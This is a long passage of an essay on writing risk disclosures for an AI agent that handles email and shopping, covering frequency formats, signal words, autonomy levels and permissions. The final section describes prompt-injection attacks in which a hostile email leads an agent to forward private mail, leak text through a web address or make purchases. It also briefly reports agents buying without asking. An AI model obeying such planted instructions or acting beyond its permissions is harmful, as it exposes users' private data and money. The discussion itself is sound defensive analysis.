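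Risks are easier to compare when they have the same denominator. In "1 in 200 email tasks and 1 in 33 shopping tasks", the smaller risk has the larger number. With "5 in 1,000 email tasks and 30 in 1,000 shopping tasks", the reader can compare 5 with 30.

The denominator also has to suit the rarest event on the list. Severe failures happen in about 1 in 2,000 tasks, which would be half a task in 1,000. Using 10,000 would give a whole number, but 10,000 tasks is almost ten years of use at 20 a week, which is too long to picture easily. A thousand tasks is about one year of use, so "a year" is a convenient denominator for this assistant, with severe failures at about one every two years.

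It is less certain how much frequencies improve on percentages. Cancer Research UK's *Confusing leaflets put patients off medication* (2009) describes research with 285 visitors to the charity's patient website, who were much more likely to understand "one in five people" correctly than "20 per cent" or a verbal description. Yang and colleagues, who reviewed the same experiments, conclude only that some readers can understand frequencies more accurately.

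Some readers get little from numbers. In Singapore, frequencies were the most popular format overall, but the 29 patients with no more than primary schooling had no clear preference. Moore and colleagues cite research in which 71% of patients at a US clinic could answer at most one of three simple questions about numbers. In the English survey, where everyone saw numbers along with the words, people without academic qualifications had nearly five times the odds that graduates had of giving a higher likelihood for "very rare" side effects, although only 44 people were in the group without qualifications.

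Well-educated readers also have trouble with frequencies. Knapp and colleagues had earlier tested official wording that gave the risk of blood clots from the contraceptive pill as a number of cases in 100,000. Fewer than one in eight women in higher education fully understood it.

### How people read an AI system's stated accuracy

People already have expectations about AI when they read a disclosure, and these vary widely. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) asked 302 American adults how accurate an AI fact-checker would be. The average answer was 70%, but individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

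In a separate experiment, the researchers told 1,072 other people that the fact-checker was either 67% or 97% accurate. The first error rate is 11 times the second, yet people rated the system's reliability at an average of 4.53 out of 7 when told 67% and 4.99 when told 97%. Calling the better system "industry-leading" and the worse one a "prototype" made no detectable difference to those ratings. The researchers suspect that some participants didn't believe the 97%. People also rated the system as less reliable when it had just contradicted their views on gun control. Users may therefore discount a developer's low failure rate even when it is accurate.

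An AI system's stated accuracy did not significantly affect how well people performed with its advice in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026). The 94 participants, mostly students in Germany, judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The system was right about 93% of the time throughout, but the screen gave its accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown. The result doesn't prove that participants ignored the label, since they could often judge the faces themselves. By contrast, a user of the example assistant usually can't check a purchase or a message until it has gone out.

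Readers may also misunderstand what a figure measures. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), some people took a chatbot's confidence score as the probability that an answer was correct. Others took it as the level of agreement among sources, or as evidence that the AI had already checked its answer. Readers could likewise misread "1%" on an agent's settings page, because it could refer to tasks, users or days. The figures in drug leaflets refer to people, so a reader used to them could conclude that 1 user in 100 has a problem and the other 99 are safe.

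A general warning that an AI can err, without a figure, does little to convey how often it errs. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants warned that the AI could err said they noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. But among those who noticed errors, the two groups' estimates of the error rate (24.4% and 20.5%) did not differ significantly.

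More specific figures seem to help. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to predict whether strangers earned more than $80,000. Most participants had help from a model that was 80% accurate, and they could better tell when to trust it if they saw its confidence in each prediction or its accuracy for similar people. This supports giving separate rates for email and shopping.

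Even a well-understood probability may not get its proper weight in a decision. Prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, describes the weight w that people give to a stated probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula with γ = 0.71, a value fitted to Americans. This gives a 1% probability the weight of about 3.6%. The formula gives 6.8% for the statin study's 2.5% risk, not far from the patients' estimate of 8.1%. But it gives only 0.4% for the 0.04% risk, which patients estimated at 2.1%, so it can't fully explain their overestimates.

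Nizri and colleagues used the formula in reverse. They altered a model's forecasts of rain and loan repayment so that people would perceive the true probabilities. People's decisions then followed the forecasts more closely, but their stated trust in the model didn't change.

A developer can't use this trick in a disclosure. To make a risk of 1 in 100 feel like 1 in 100, the developer would have to print about 1 in 650, which would be false and would mislead every reader who took it literally.

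### Three versions of the example's sentence

None of these AI experiments asked people how they interpret "common" or "1 in 100" when those terms describe an agent's mistakes. The drug studies are therefore the best available guide to how users would read the following three sentences, but the developer still has to test these predicted readings.

The statement "Mistakes are common" is correct on the European scale. If users read it as the statin patients did, they will expect about one task in three to go wrong, or about seven mistakes in a week of 20 tasks. That is an interpretation error of +1.5, slightly worse than Ben's.

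If a disclosure reads "The assistant makes mistakes in 1% of tasks," a threefold overestimate, like the one for constipation, would put the risk at about 3% per task, an error of about +0.5 on a log10 scale. But someone who overlooks "of tasks" may take 1% as the chance of ever having a problem and greatly underestimate the risk.

"If you give the assistant 20 tasks a week, expect about 10 mistakes a year: 6 wrong purchases and 4 messages to the wrong person." This wording should come closest to being read correctly, since the reader has nothing to convert and can't mistake tasks for users. But "10 mistakes" may sound worse than "1%" to people who don't consider that a year contains about 1,000 tasks. Someone who gives the assistant two tasks a week also has to scale the figure down to one mistake a year.

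The developer can reduce both problems by also stating the number of tasks. The first two sentences of the draft risk statement become: "In our latest tests, 20 of 2,000 tasks went wrong, or 10 in every 1,000. If you give the assistant 20 similar tasks a week (about 1,000 a year), you can expect about 6 wrong purchases and 4 messages to the wrong person a year, and probably more mistakes if you use it mostly for shopping." The sentence about hidden instructions stays the same because the developer still has no rate for them.

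## Signal words, symbols and risk tiers

The draft disclosure for the example assistant now gives the number of mistakes to expect, but not their severity. Sending one set of medical results to a stranger could do far more harm than six wrong orders of printer paper a year. Chemical labels mark severity with a single word, and a developer with little space may want to do the same.

### How a chemical gets its signal word

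A signal word is a word such as "Danger" or "Warning" that marks how severe a hazard is. The main international rules for choosing one are in the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS), which countries adopt into their own laws. A supplier sorts a chemical into hazard classes, such as acute toxicity or flammability, and then into numbered categories within each class, where category 1 is the most severe. The category determines the label. In the tenth edition, the United Nations (2023) assigns "Danger" mostly to categories 1 and 2 and "Warning" mostly to the less severe ones.

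OSHA's *Appendix C to §1910.1200*, which applies the system to American workplaces, prescribes these labels for chemicals that are poisonous to swallow:

| Hazard category | Signal word | Symbol | Hazard statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Danger | Skull and crossbones | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | Danger | Skull and crossbones | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | Warning | Exclamation mark | Harmful if swallowed |

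The hazard statement in the last column separates category 1 ("fatal") from category 3 ("toxic"), which share the signal word "Danger". Readers also learn from "if swallowed" how the harm happens, and so how to avoid it. Precautionary statements give instructions, such as "wear eye protection". A label usually has no more than six of these, according to *Hazard statements, precautionary statements and signal words*, a guide from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

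A label has only one signal word. If any of a product's hazards requires "Danger", the supplier leaves out "Warning", so the signal word can't show how many severe hazards the product has.

Signal words sometimes reflect the strength of the evidence rather than the severity of the harm. "Danger" goes with "May cause cancer" and "Warning" with "Suspected of causing cancer", although the cancer is just as bad in both cases. A few hazards get no signal word, including the one with the statement "May cause harm to breast-fed children", so a missing word doesn't prove that a product is harmless.

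Labels on machines and other products use the same signal words as chemical labels, but with different meanings. *Designing Effective Product Safety Labels*, from *In Compliance Magazine*, gives the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) definitions. "Danger" means that a situation will cause death or serious injury if people don't avoid it, and "Warning" means that it could. "Caution" is for minor or moderate injuries, and "Notice" is for matters that don't involve injury, such as damage to equipment. "Warning" on a lawn mower therefore means that the harm is less likely than under "Danger", whereas on a bottle of solvent it usually means that the harm is less severe.

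### What readers make of the words

Most of the studies that Wogalter and colleagues reviewed found that readers ranked "Danger" highest and "Notice" lowest, but did not clearly separate "Warning" from "Caution". In *Communicating Severity of Hazard with the Signal Word on a Safety Sign* (Jensen and McCammack, 2004), 59 college students rated the severity that five words conveyed. "Deadly" came first and "Danger" second, "Warning" and "Caution" tied for third, and "Notice" came last. The GHS has only two signal words, so it avoids the pair that people confuse. *Chinese perceptions of implied hazard for signal words* found only minor differences between Chinese and American participants, so the ranking isn't peculiar to Americans.

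People distinguish less well between signal words when they aren't thinking about them. *Influence of Warning Label Signal Words on Perceived Hazard Level* (Wogalter, 1994) reports a study in which 135 students and shoppers rated household products in what they thought was market research. Some labels had a brief warning headed "Note", "Caution", "Warning", "Danger" or "Lethal", and others had the warning without a signal word. Adding a signal word made products seem more hazardous. "Danger" had a stronger effect than "Note", but words that design guidelines usually recommend, such as "Caution" and "Warning", did not differ significantly from each other.

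An agent's user is more like those shoppers than like the students, because the user sees one word on one product and has nothing to compare it with. Whether a signal word appears will probably affect that user more than which word it is. This is a reason to leave signal words off trivial notices, where they would only push readers toward overestimating the risk. *Investigating the perceived hazard of warning signal words* (Hellier, Wright and Edworthy, 2000), which reports a British survey, similarly supports using signal words to communicate hazard but calls for more research on the specific words that standards recommend.

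### Symbols work better with training

In *Analysis of the Comprehensibility of Chemical Hazard Communication Tools*, Ta, Mokhtar and colleagues (2010) tested 150 industrial workers in Malaysia. Almost all the GHS symbols met the ISO comprehension criterion, which Wogalter and colleagues give as 67% correct. The researchers concluded that training and education improve comprehension, but they based this on comparisons between groups of workers who may also have differed in other ways.

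Other groups did worse. In *Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards*, a study of 68 hospital cleaners in Tehran, only 2 of 11 GHS symbols met ANSI's 85% criterion. The stricter pass mark explains part of the contrast with Malaysia, since at least six of the symbols would have passed at 67%. But *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* describes a South African study in which only 3 of 12 symbols were understood by more than half of the workers: the skull and crossbones (81%), the flammable symbol (61%) and the explosive symbol (54%). The review names insufficient training as a likely cause.

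Software developers like to use an exclamation mark, but it has done poorly in studies. The GHS uses it for skin irritants, and only 25% of the Tehran cleaners understood that sign, the lowest score of all. In Wogalter's experiment, adding an exclamation mark in a triangle to "Danger" or "Lethal" did not significantly change how hazardous a product seemed.

Agent users may not need a safety course to learn what risk symbols mean. Sattler and colleagues found that telling people a symbol's meaning once can greatly improve comprehension, and a developer could do this on the setup screen. Users who know what a symbol means may still not know how to act on it. People understood Canada's flame and poison symbols in general terms but had trouble working out which precautions a particular product required.

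### Severe hazards with a low risk

The United Nations summarizes the relation between hazard and risk in a simple formula:

hazard × exposure = risk

Signal words cover only the hazard, not the chance of exposure to it. A bottle of poison has the same label in a locked cabinet as on a kitchen table, although a child is far more likely to drink from the one on the table.

A reader could easily take "Danger" to mean that harm is likely, which is correct under the ANSI definition. It is unclear how often people read chemical labels this way. Jensen and McCammack asked their students about severity, so the answers don't show how likely the students thought harm was.

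This error could be very large for agents. Suppose two email agents can both send medical results to a stranger, but one does so in 1 of 2,000 tasks and the other in 1 of 2 million. A scale that grades only hazard labels both "Danger". A user who reads the word as "about 1 in 2,000" is right about the first agent but overestimates the second agent's risk a thousandfold, an interpretation error of +3.

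Defenders of hazard labels can reply that "Danger" is meant to make people follow handling rules, and that people shouldn't use it to estimate odds. The United Nations describes the purpose of hazard communication as alerting users to a hazard and to the need to minimize exposure. Gloves are cheap, so people should wear them whatever the exact odds of a burn. The UN's *Consumer Product Labelling Based on the Likelihood of Injury* (2017), an annex to the GHS, adds that users have a right to know about hazards, that the information encourages them to choose safer products, and that suppliers can't always predict exposure.

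This is a good defense of workplace labels, because workers also get training and detailed safety data sheets. It is weaker for consumers, who often have only the label. The annex allows national authorities to consider likelihood when they decide on labels for long-term health hazards in consumer products. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, recommends a cancer label if foreseeable use raises a person's lifetime risk by more than one in a million. Information supplied with medicines goes further and describes risks instead of intrinsic hazards, because patients take a known dose on purpose.

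An agent is more like a medicine than a solvent because its users expose themselves to it deliberately, its developer can count the tasks, and users have to decide how much to use it. Following the handling rules can also be burdensome. Ben can't tell whether his 40 minutes of checking a week are worthwhile without knowing how often the assistant fails. The defense does hold for precautions that take little effort. For example, keeping medical records out of the assistant's reach makes sense whether it would leak them once in two years or once in two hundred years.

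### What short AI labels gain and lose

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) presents a summary label for AI systems. Three focus groups with 12 people helped to design the card, which describes a system's purpose, benefits, risks, safeguards and data. A colored bar shows which of the EU AI Act's four risk levels applies to the system, and a QR code links to a full report.

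The researchers then tested the card on 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who resembled the US population. Each participant wrote two emails for or against an AI system in a supermarket, one using a card and the other a longer report with similar content. One system recognized customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read license plates in the parking lot. Two of the researchers scored the emails out of 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

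| Group | Email score with card | Email score with report | Time with card | Time with report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 2.92 | 1.91 | 5 min 26 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Developers | 3.53 | 2.17 | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 40 s |
| Compliance experts | 3.59 | 2.31 | 7 min 24 s | 9 min 55 s |

The card helped people write better emails in less time, and 70% of the public preferred it. But the experiment didn't measure how well they understood the risk. Emails scored higher if they made a clear recommendation and gave varied arguments about risks, data and benefits, which are easy to find on a well-organized card. Someone could mention every risk, score 5 and still believe that the checkout misidentifies half of all customers.

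The colored bar has the same weakness as "Danger". The AI Act puts the checkout in the "high risk" tier because of its extensive use of biometric identification, regardless of how often it makes mistakes. The colors may not help much either, because the bar is dark orange for high risk and yellow for limited risk, and Bogucka and colleagues cite research showing that people often can't tell whether orange or yellow means more risk. The text below the bar does explain the tier.

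Some participants thought the card left out too much. One developer suspected that "there may be something missing in the big picture". Bogucka and colleagues also cite a test of AI model cards in which non-experts found the short version easier to understand but slightly less trustworthy.

Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, examined labels that compress information even further. They interviewed 16 people about color-coded labels, based on the EU's energy labels, for image recognition models. Each label graded a model's accuracy, robustness, speed and energy use and combined them into an overall score. Interviewees liked how quickly they could decide, and one compared the experience to shopping for a washing machine.

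The 16 interviewees had more trouble explaining what the grades meant. The researchers counted 20 remarks that showed confusion about the overall score, 18 about robustness and 14 about the colors and relative grading. One interviewee asked, "what does it mean for me when it is green?" Another thought "robustness" meant that the model rarely hallucinates, when it meant how well the model performs on deliberately altered inputs. The group is too small to show how common these mistakes are, but 15 of the 16 had practical experience with AI, so the general public is unlikely to do better.

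The labels also affected what people paid attention to. Interviewees mentioned energy use as often as accuracy when they discussed the labels, and seemed more concerned about resources than they had been earlier in the interview. A label that shows only how severe an agent's failures are could similarly make users forget to ask how often those failures happen.

### Grading the example assistant on one scale

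A developer could adapt the GHS to agents by assigning "Danger" to those that could do irreversible or critical harm, "Warning" to those that could cause a loss the user can recover, and no signal word to the rest.

The example assistant gets "Danger" because it could send medical results to a stranger. Almost every other agent that can send email gets the same label. Reducing the failure rate from 1 in 100 tasks to 1 in 10,000 wouldn't change it. Under the ANSI definitions, the assistant would get only "Notice", because its mistakes don't physically injure anyone. Since the same product would be at the top of one scale and near the bottom of the other, a signal word means little unless the developer also publishes the thresholds behind it. Published thresholds would also let outsiders check the grade, which matters when developers grade their own products. Nearly half of Fischer and colleagues'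 interviewees worried that even an outside labeling authority might not be objective.

Combining likelihood and severity into one grade can hide differences that matter to users. A $2 mistake that happens in 1 of 20 tasks and a $200 mistake that happens in 1 of 2,000 tasks both cost an average of 10 cents per task. A scale based on average cost gives them the same grade, but a user can ignore the first and may want a lower spending limit because of the second.

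### Grading it on two scales

A better scheme has one mark for harm and another for likelihood. For harm, the developer can use the four grades from Reward Hacking in the Wild: negligible, minor, significant and severe. For likelihood, it can use three bands: more than once a year, once every 1 to 10 years, and less than once every 10 years. These bands avoid words like "common" and "rare", which readers misinterpret, but the disclosure needs to state how much use they assume.

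| What can go wrong | Harm | How often, at 20 tasks a week |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the wrong item, for up to $100 | Minor, if the shop accepts returns | More than once a year (about 6 times) |
| Sends an ordinary message to the wrong person | Negligible | More than once a year (about 4 times) |
| Sends private information to the wrong person | Severe | Once in 1 to 10 years (about once in 2 years) |
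| Follows hidden instructions in an email or web page | Up to severe | Not measured |

The table separates the frequent mistakes from the serious ones, which neither the signal word "Danger" nor an average could do. But it is longer than a signal word, and nobody has tested whether users read it correctly.

The third row is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from a single test failure and its 95% interval covers all three bands. The United Nations recommends cautious assumptions when estimating consumers' risk, and these would put the row in the top band, at about three failures a year. But that is almost six times the developer's best estimate. It is better to print the best estimate and say that it is based on one failure.

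An empty cell could mean that the developer tested for a failure and found it very unlikely, that the agent can't fail in that way, or that nobody checked. Since most developers publish no safety results for their agents, the last explanation would often be true, but a reader in a hurry might well assume the first. The developer should therefore fill in every cell, either with a band or with "not possible" or "not measured". The lowest band means that the failure happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, so the developer would need about 30,000 test runs without that failure to claim it.

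If there is no room for the table, the developer can describe the severe failure in a sentence. Wogalter and colleagues list four parts of a warning: a signal word, the hazard, its consequences and instructions for avoiding it. Sattler and colleagues caution that this advice rests mainly on what people say they prefer, and that a warning may not need all four. The evidence for naming specific consequences is better. Wogalter and colleagues report that explicit warnings, such as "Severe lung injury can result" instead of "You could be injured", help people understand the hazard and make them intend to be more careful.

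The draft disclosure doesn't need a signal word, but it could add these sentences: "About once every two years, the assistant may send the wrong person a message containing something private, such as medical results, and you can't take it back. This estimate is based on one case in 2,000 test tasks. To avoid this, don't give the assistant access to private documents."

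## Describing how much an agent does without asking

The draft disclosure for the example assistant now covers how often mistakes happen and how bad they can be, but not whether users will get a chance to catch them. If the assistant shows its user each message before sending it, a careful user can keep medical results from going to a stranger. If it sends messages without asking, the user finds out about a mistake afterwards or not at all.

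### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides autonomy into five levels and names each one after the role left to the user. The last column of this table adds what each role means for the user's attention.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user has to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Acts only when the user calls on it or approves | Each result as it appears |
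| 2 | Collaborator | Does its share of a joint plan | The agent's share, in case the user needs to take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for preferences and expertise | The agent's questions and the direction of the work |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it gets stuck or needs approval for a consequential step | The requests for approval, and whatever the agent did without asking |
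| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision itself | The activity log, for reasons to use the off switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level 1, the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a page on request. At level 2, the user edits the agent's plan and keeps some steps, such as analyzing the data. At level 3, the agent does the research and asks which topics to explore further. The user can pause it and request changes but can't take over. A level 4 agent interrupts only for things like a login or a quick confirmation of the report's format, and a level 5 agent just delivers the report.

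The model and its tools are the same at all five levels. Users can't tell how autonomous an agent is from how clever it seems, because a very capable agent can ask before every step and a weak one can run unattended.

Level 4 may be the hardest level for a user to supervise. The user is an approver who sees only what the agent chooses to ask about, whereas an operator sees everything because nothing happens without them. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential. They also warn that users who have stopped paying attention may approve requests without thinking, which is a problem for the design of permission prompts.

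### Why a level number isn't enough

Level numbers are useful to specialists. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. But someone who sees "Level 4" on a product page learns much less from the label.

One reason is that other scales use the same numbers differently. The best-known scale is the one for cars from SAE, the engineering standards body. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* explains that a Level 4 car drives without the driver's input, but only in certain places or conditions. A reader who knows this could conclude that a level 4 agent needs nothing from them, when their job is to approve its most consequential actions. Role names can also be misread. In the competing definitions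 that Lassiter and Bent (2026) survey in *Defining AI Agents*, "consultant" refers to the AI on one scale and to the user on another.

An autonomy level also leaves out what the agent can affect. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs calculations in the background all day without supervision. It has high autonomy but can do little harm because its only tool is a calculator. An agent with a bank card could be at a lower level and still cost its user far more.

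Staufer and colleagues applied the scale to the 30 agents in their index and found that most operate across a range of levels. Within one chat product, ordinary conversation can be level 1 and a "deep research" mode levels 3 to 5. They put ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4 and the browser agent Comet at 4 to 5. HubSpot's business agents are at levels 1 to 3 while a customer sets them up, then at level 5 once events such as a database change trigger them automatically. A label reading "Levels 2–4" would be accurate, but it wouldn't help users predict the level of their next request. Staufer and colleagues warn that users of a chat agent may not anticipate which request will lead to real actions.

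The example assistant would probably count as level 4, since it asks for approval only before purchases over $100. But a user who never buys anything that expensive approves nothing, and the assistant sends every message without showing it to them first. The label "approver" would lead that user to expect much more control than they have.

### What drivers thought "Autopilot" allowed

Driver assistance is the best-documented case of people misreading how much a machine does by itself. *What's in a name?* (2020) reports on a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 drivers, which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, commissioned in 2018. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five system names, chosen at random, so about 800 people answered for each name. The names were Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist,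 BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, which both Audi and Acura used.

All five systems were SAE Level 2, meaning the car helps with steering and speed while the driver stays alert. Participants heard only the name, without the brand or any description. According to FenderBender's *Tesla Drivers Confused by Autopilot Mode*, 48% of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. "Autopilot" also led substantially more people to think they could safely read a book or text. *IIHS Studies Reveal People are Confused About Driver Assists* adds that 6% thought a nap would be fine with "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the other names.

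This survey measured understanding, because its questions had right answers. Nobody should nap in any of these cars, so the 3% shows that some people will misread almost any name, and "Autopilot" added another three percentage points. The hands-off result is odder because, as Digital Trends notes, Super Cruise did let drivers take their hands off the wheel in the right conditions, yet "Autopilot" sounded more capable.

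Tesla objected that the survey didn't represent its owners or people who had used Autopilot. That is a fair objection to applying the 48% figure to owners, who have had a chance to learn what the system does. But it doesn't explain why the other names did better, because participants knew nothing about those systems either.

The survey didn't test whether drivers understand SAE's level numbers, so the case against labeling an agent with only a number depends on the problems described above. The survey does show how much a name can matter when the level stays the same.

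### California's case against Tesla

A misleading name can also get a company into legal trouble. From May 2021, Tesla advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" on its website, along with a system designed to complete trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat," although the cars could not drive themselves.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reports in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023 and ruled in December 2025 that the marketing violated state law. A judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days, but the DMV first gave the company 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". Tesla dropped the name from its California marketing and avoided the suspension. It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving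 (Supervised)".

In February 2026, Tesla nevertheless sued to reverse the ruling. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*, Tesla argues that the DMV never proved that the names had confused consumers. A developer can find out whether its own product name confuses people by asking a sample of them what they think the product does.

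Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla's European websites now use "Tesla Assisted Driving", while the American site keeps "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The European name implies that a person is still driving, whereas the American one leaves readers to work out how a car can fully drive itself and still need supervision. An agent called "fully autonomous (with approvals)" would have the same problem.

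### What new users expected of Operator and Manus

People both overestimate and underestimate agents. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people in the United States use two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. None had used an agent before, although 20 used generative AI daily or almost daily. Participants thought aloud as they worked on two 20-minute tasks, drawn from planning a holiday, making slides for a talk and budgeting $2,000 for their own development.

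Some participants expected too little of the agent. They gave it only the first step of a task, planning to give it the rest later, but it treated that step as the whole job. One thought the agent would need source material to make slides and was pleased when it did the research by itself. Others hesitated to send a prompt because they feared it would start more work than they wanted. The researchers call this "prompt gambling".

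The "Take Over" button caused another misunderstanding. Operator prompted users to take over so that they could sign in to Google Slides and then hand control back. One participant thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves and complained, "you're throwing the job back at me". Others wished for a pause or stop button. Designers should therefore name a control so that users know what they have to do and what happens next, as in "Sign in, then let the agent continue".

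Users also had trouble noticing errors. Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error, and Operator sometimes froze without an error message, so many didn't realize it had failed. Telling users to stop the agent if it makes a mistake is of little use when they can't see the mistake.

The researchers could confirm that these were real misunderstandings by comparing what participants said with what the agents did. But they didn't ask everyone the same factual questions, so the study can't show what share of users would misread a given feature. Most participants had a university degree, and Operator has since become part of ChatGPT Agent. Average usability scores were mostly "good" or "excellent" despite the confusion, which is another reason not to treat satisfaction as a sign of understanding.

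The two products also show how hard it is to assign a level. Feng and colleagues put Operator at level 2 and Manus at level 4, based on public releases and demonstrations. Yet Manus had a "Take Over" button too, and the ability to transfer control is one of the features they require for level 2.

### Feature lists and the word "autonomous"

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, tested how much people infer about an agent's behavior from a list of its features. They showed 270 American Reddit users a page with a built-in AI assistant. For some participants the assistant only summarized the post, and for others it also tagged the topic and checked facts. Some in each group also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output.

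People who saw three functions rated the assistant as more multifunctional, the only main effect that survived a correction for testing six outcomes. Neither the display nor the explanation reliably affected how intelligent or humanlike the assistant seemed, or any of three kinds of trust. In an exploratory analysis, people who knew more about AI responded more strongly to the extra functions, so a feature list may be least useful to readers who know less about AI and need the most help.

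The experiment measured perceptions, so none of the ratings could be right or wrong. The assistant took no actions for its users, and the researchers didn't ask how much it would do without permission. Still, if people infer so little from a display of functions, a developer shouldn't expect them to understand from "handles your email and shopping" that the assistant sends messages without showing them to the user first.

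*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 people, in which an AI was described as autonomous, as sentient (able to sense and feel), as both or as neither. Describing it as autonomous made people see AI in general as more threatening, and did so more than describing it as sentient. Describing it as sentient raised its perceived autonomy more than describing it as autonomous raised its perceived sentience. A developer who gives an agent a warm, emotional personality might therefore lead users to think that it acts more independently than it does.

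These experiments measured attitudes and impressions, such as how threatened people felt, which have no correct answer. "Autonomous" also meant that the AI could govern itself, a much stronger claim than that it can order printer paper without asking. On a product page, the word could make Ben more anxious and still leave him unsure what the assistant will buy.

### The example assistant's autonomy statement

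"Works like an assistant" sounds friendlier than "autonomous" but is no more informative. According to Staufer and colleagues, Perplexity, the developer of Comet, has defended agents that ignore websites' instructions to automated visitors by arguing that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant".

A human assistant usually asks when something is unclear, and users seem to expect the same from an agent. One of Shome and colleagues' participants complained that the agent planning a holiday never asked whether they wanted one bed or two. Users who read "works like an assistant" may well expect the example assistant to check with them before a doubtful purchase, which it doesn't do. The phrase is also too vague for any particular purchase to prove it false. Even the term "AI agent" doesn't specify how much a product does without asking. Of the 102 products marketed as agents that Shome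 and colleagues reviewed, 98 offered to retrieve information and only 36 offered automation.

A better statement describes behavior. It covers what the assistant does unasked, what it asks about first, how to stop it and what the user can't undo. Suppose the assistant has a Stop button that cancels any step it hasn't yet taken. The developer could add this to the disclosure:

"The assistant sends emails and makes purchases of up to $100 each without asking you. It asks you before any purchase over $100. You can press Stop to end a task, but this won't bring back emails it has already sent or cancel orders it has already placed. Whether you get a refund depends on the shop."

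None of the experiments above compared a statement like this with a level or a slogan, so its advantage is a prediction. But a reader can use it to answer practical questions that "Level 4" and "works like an assistant" leave open, such as whether they will see an email before it goes out. A tester can also check those answers against what the assistant does.

Without the word "each", some readers would take $100 as a total. Someone who gives the assistant four shopping tasks in a week could spend $400 without seeing a request for approval.

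"It asks you before any purchase over $100" is a promise, so the developer has to know that it is true. If ordinary software blocks the payment until the user agrees, the developer can make the promise without qualification. If the AI model decides when to ask, it will sometimes get this wrong, as Operator did when it bought the $31 eggs without asking. Even if the model asked every time in 300 test purchases, that would not rule out a failure rate of about 1%. When the model decides, the developer should therefore write "It is meant to ask you" and give the test result.

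The sentence about stopping needs the same care. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in their index. Four others had no documented way to do this, although they run autonomously, and some business platforms only let customers stop all their agents at once. Users can also rarely press Stop in time to prevent an action that takes two seconds, so the statement explains what stopping won't do.

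The statement has to change whenever the user changes the settings. If someone lowers the limit to $20, the limit in the text should change to $20. If they make the assistant show every email before sending it, the first sentence should mention only purchases. A fixed text on a help page can describe only the default settings, and should be labeled that way.

If a banner has room for only one line, the developer can keep what users are least likely to guess: "Sends emails and spends up to $100 per purchase without asking you." This line doesn't mention the Stop button, which users can see on the screen, or that sent emails can't be taken back, which most users already know.

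## Describing what an agent can read, change and spend

The autonomy statement for the example assistant covers what the assistant does without asking. Users also need to know what it can access. Developers usually present this as a list of permissions, such as "Access your email", "Open web pages" and "Use your saved card". Someone can understand every line and still misjudge the risk, because much of the harm comes from combinations of permissions and each line covers both harmless and harmful acts.

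### Harm from combined permissions

Suppose a stranger sends the user an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant tries to follow them. The result depends on the assistant's permissions.

| What the assistant can do | What the hostile email could cause |
|---|---|
| Read email | A misleading summary |
| Send emails that the user dictates | Nothing, because the assistant never reads the hostile email |
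| Read and send email | The assistant forwards private emails to the stranger |
| Read email and open web pages | The assistant adds private text to a web address and opens it, which passes the text to the stranger |
| Read email and pay by card | The assistant buys something the user doesn't want |

The permissions to read and to send each carry little risk here, but together they let a stranger steal private emails. A user who judged them one at a time would miss this.

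*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three things that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can control, and a way to send data out. An email account can supply all three, because it holds private messages, accepts messages from anyone and can send them. In one of Willison's examples, an email contains instructions for an assistant to forward the user's password reset emails and then delete them. "Access your email" can therefore also mean access to any account whose password the user can reset by email.

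Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The example assistant has all three and sends emails without approval, so it breaks the rule. Its developer could comply by requiring the user to approve each draft or by letting the assistant read only content from trusted sources.

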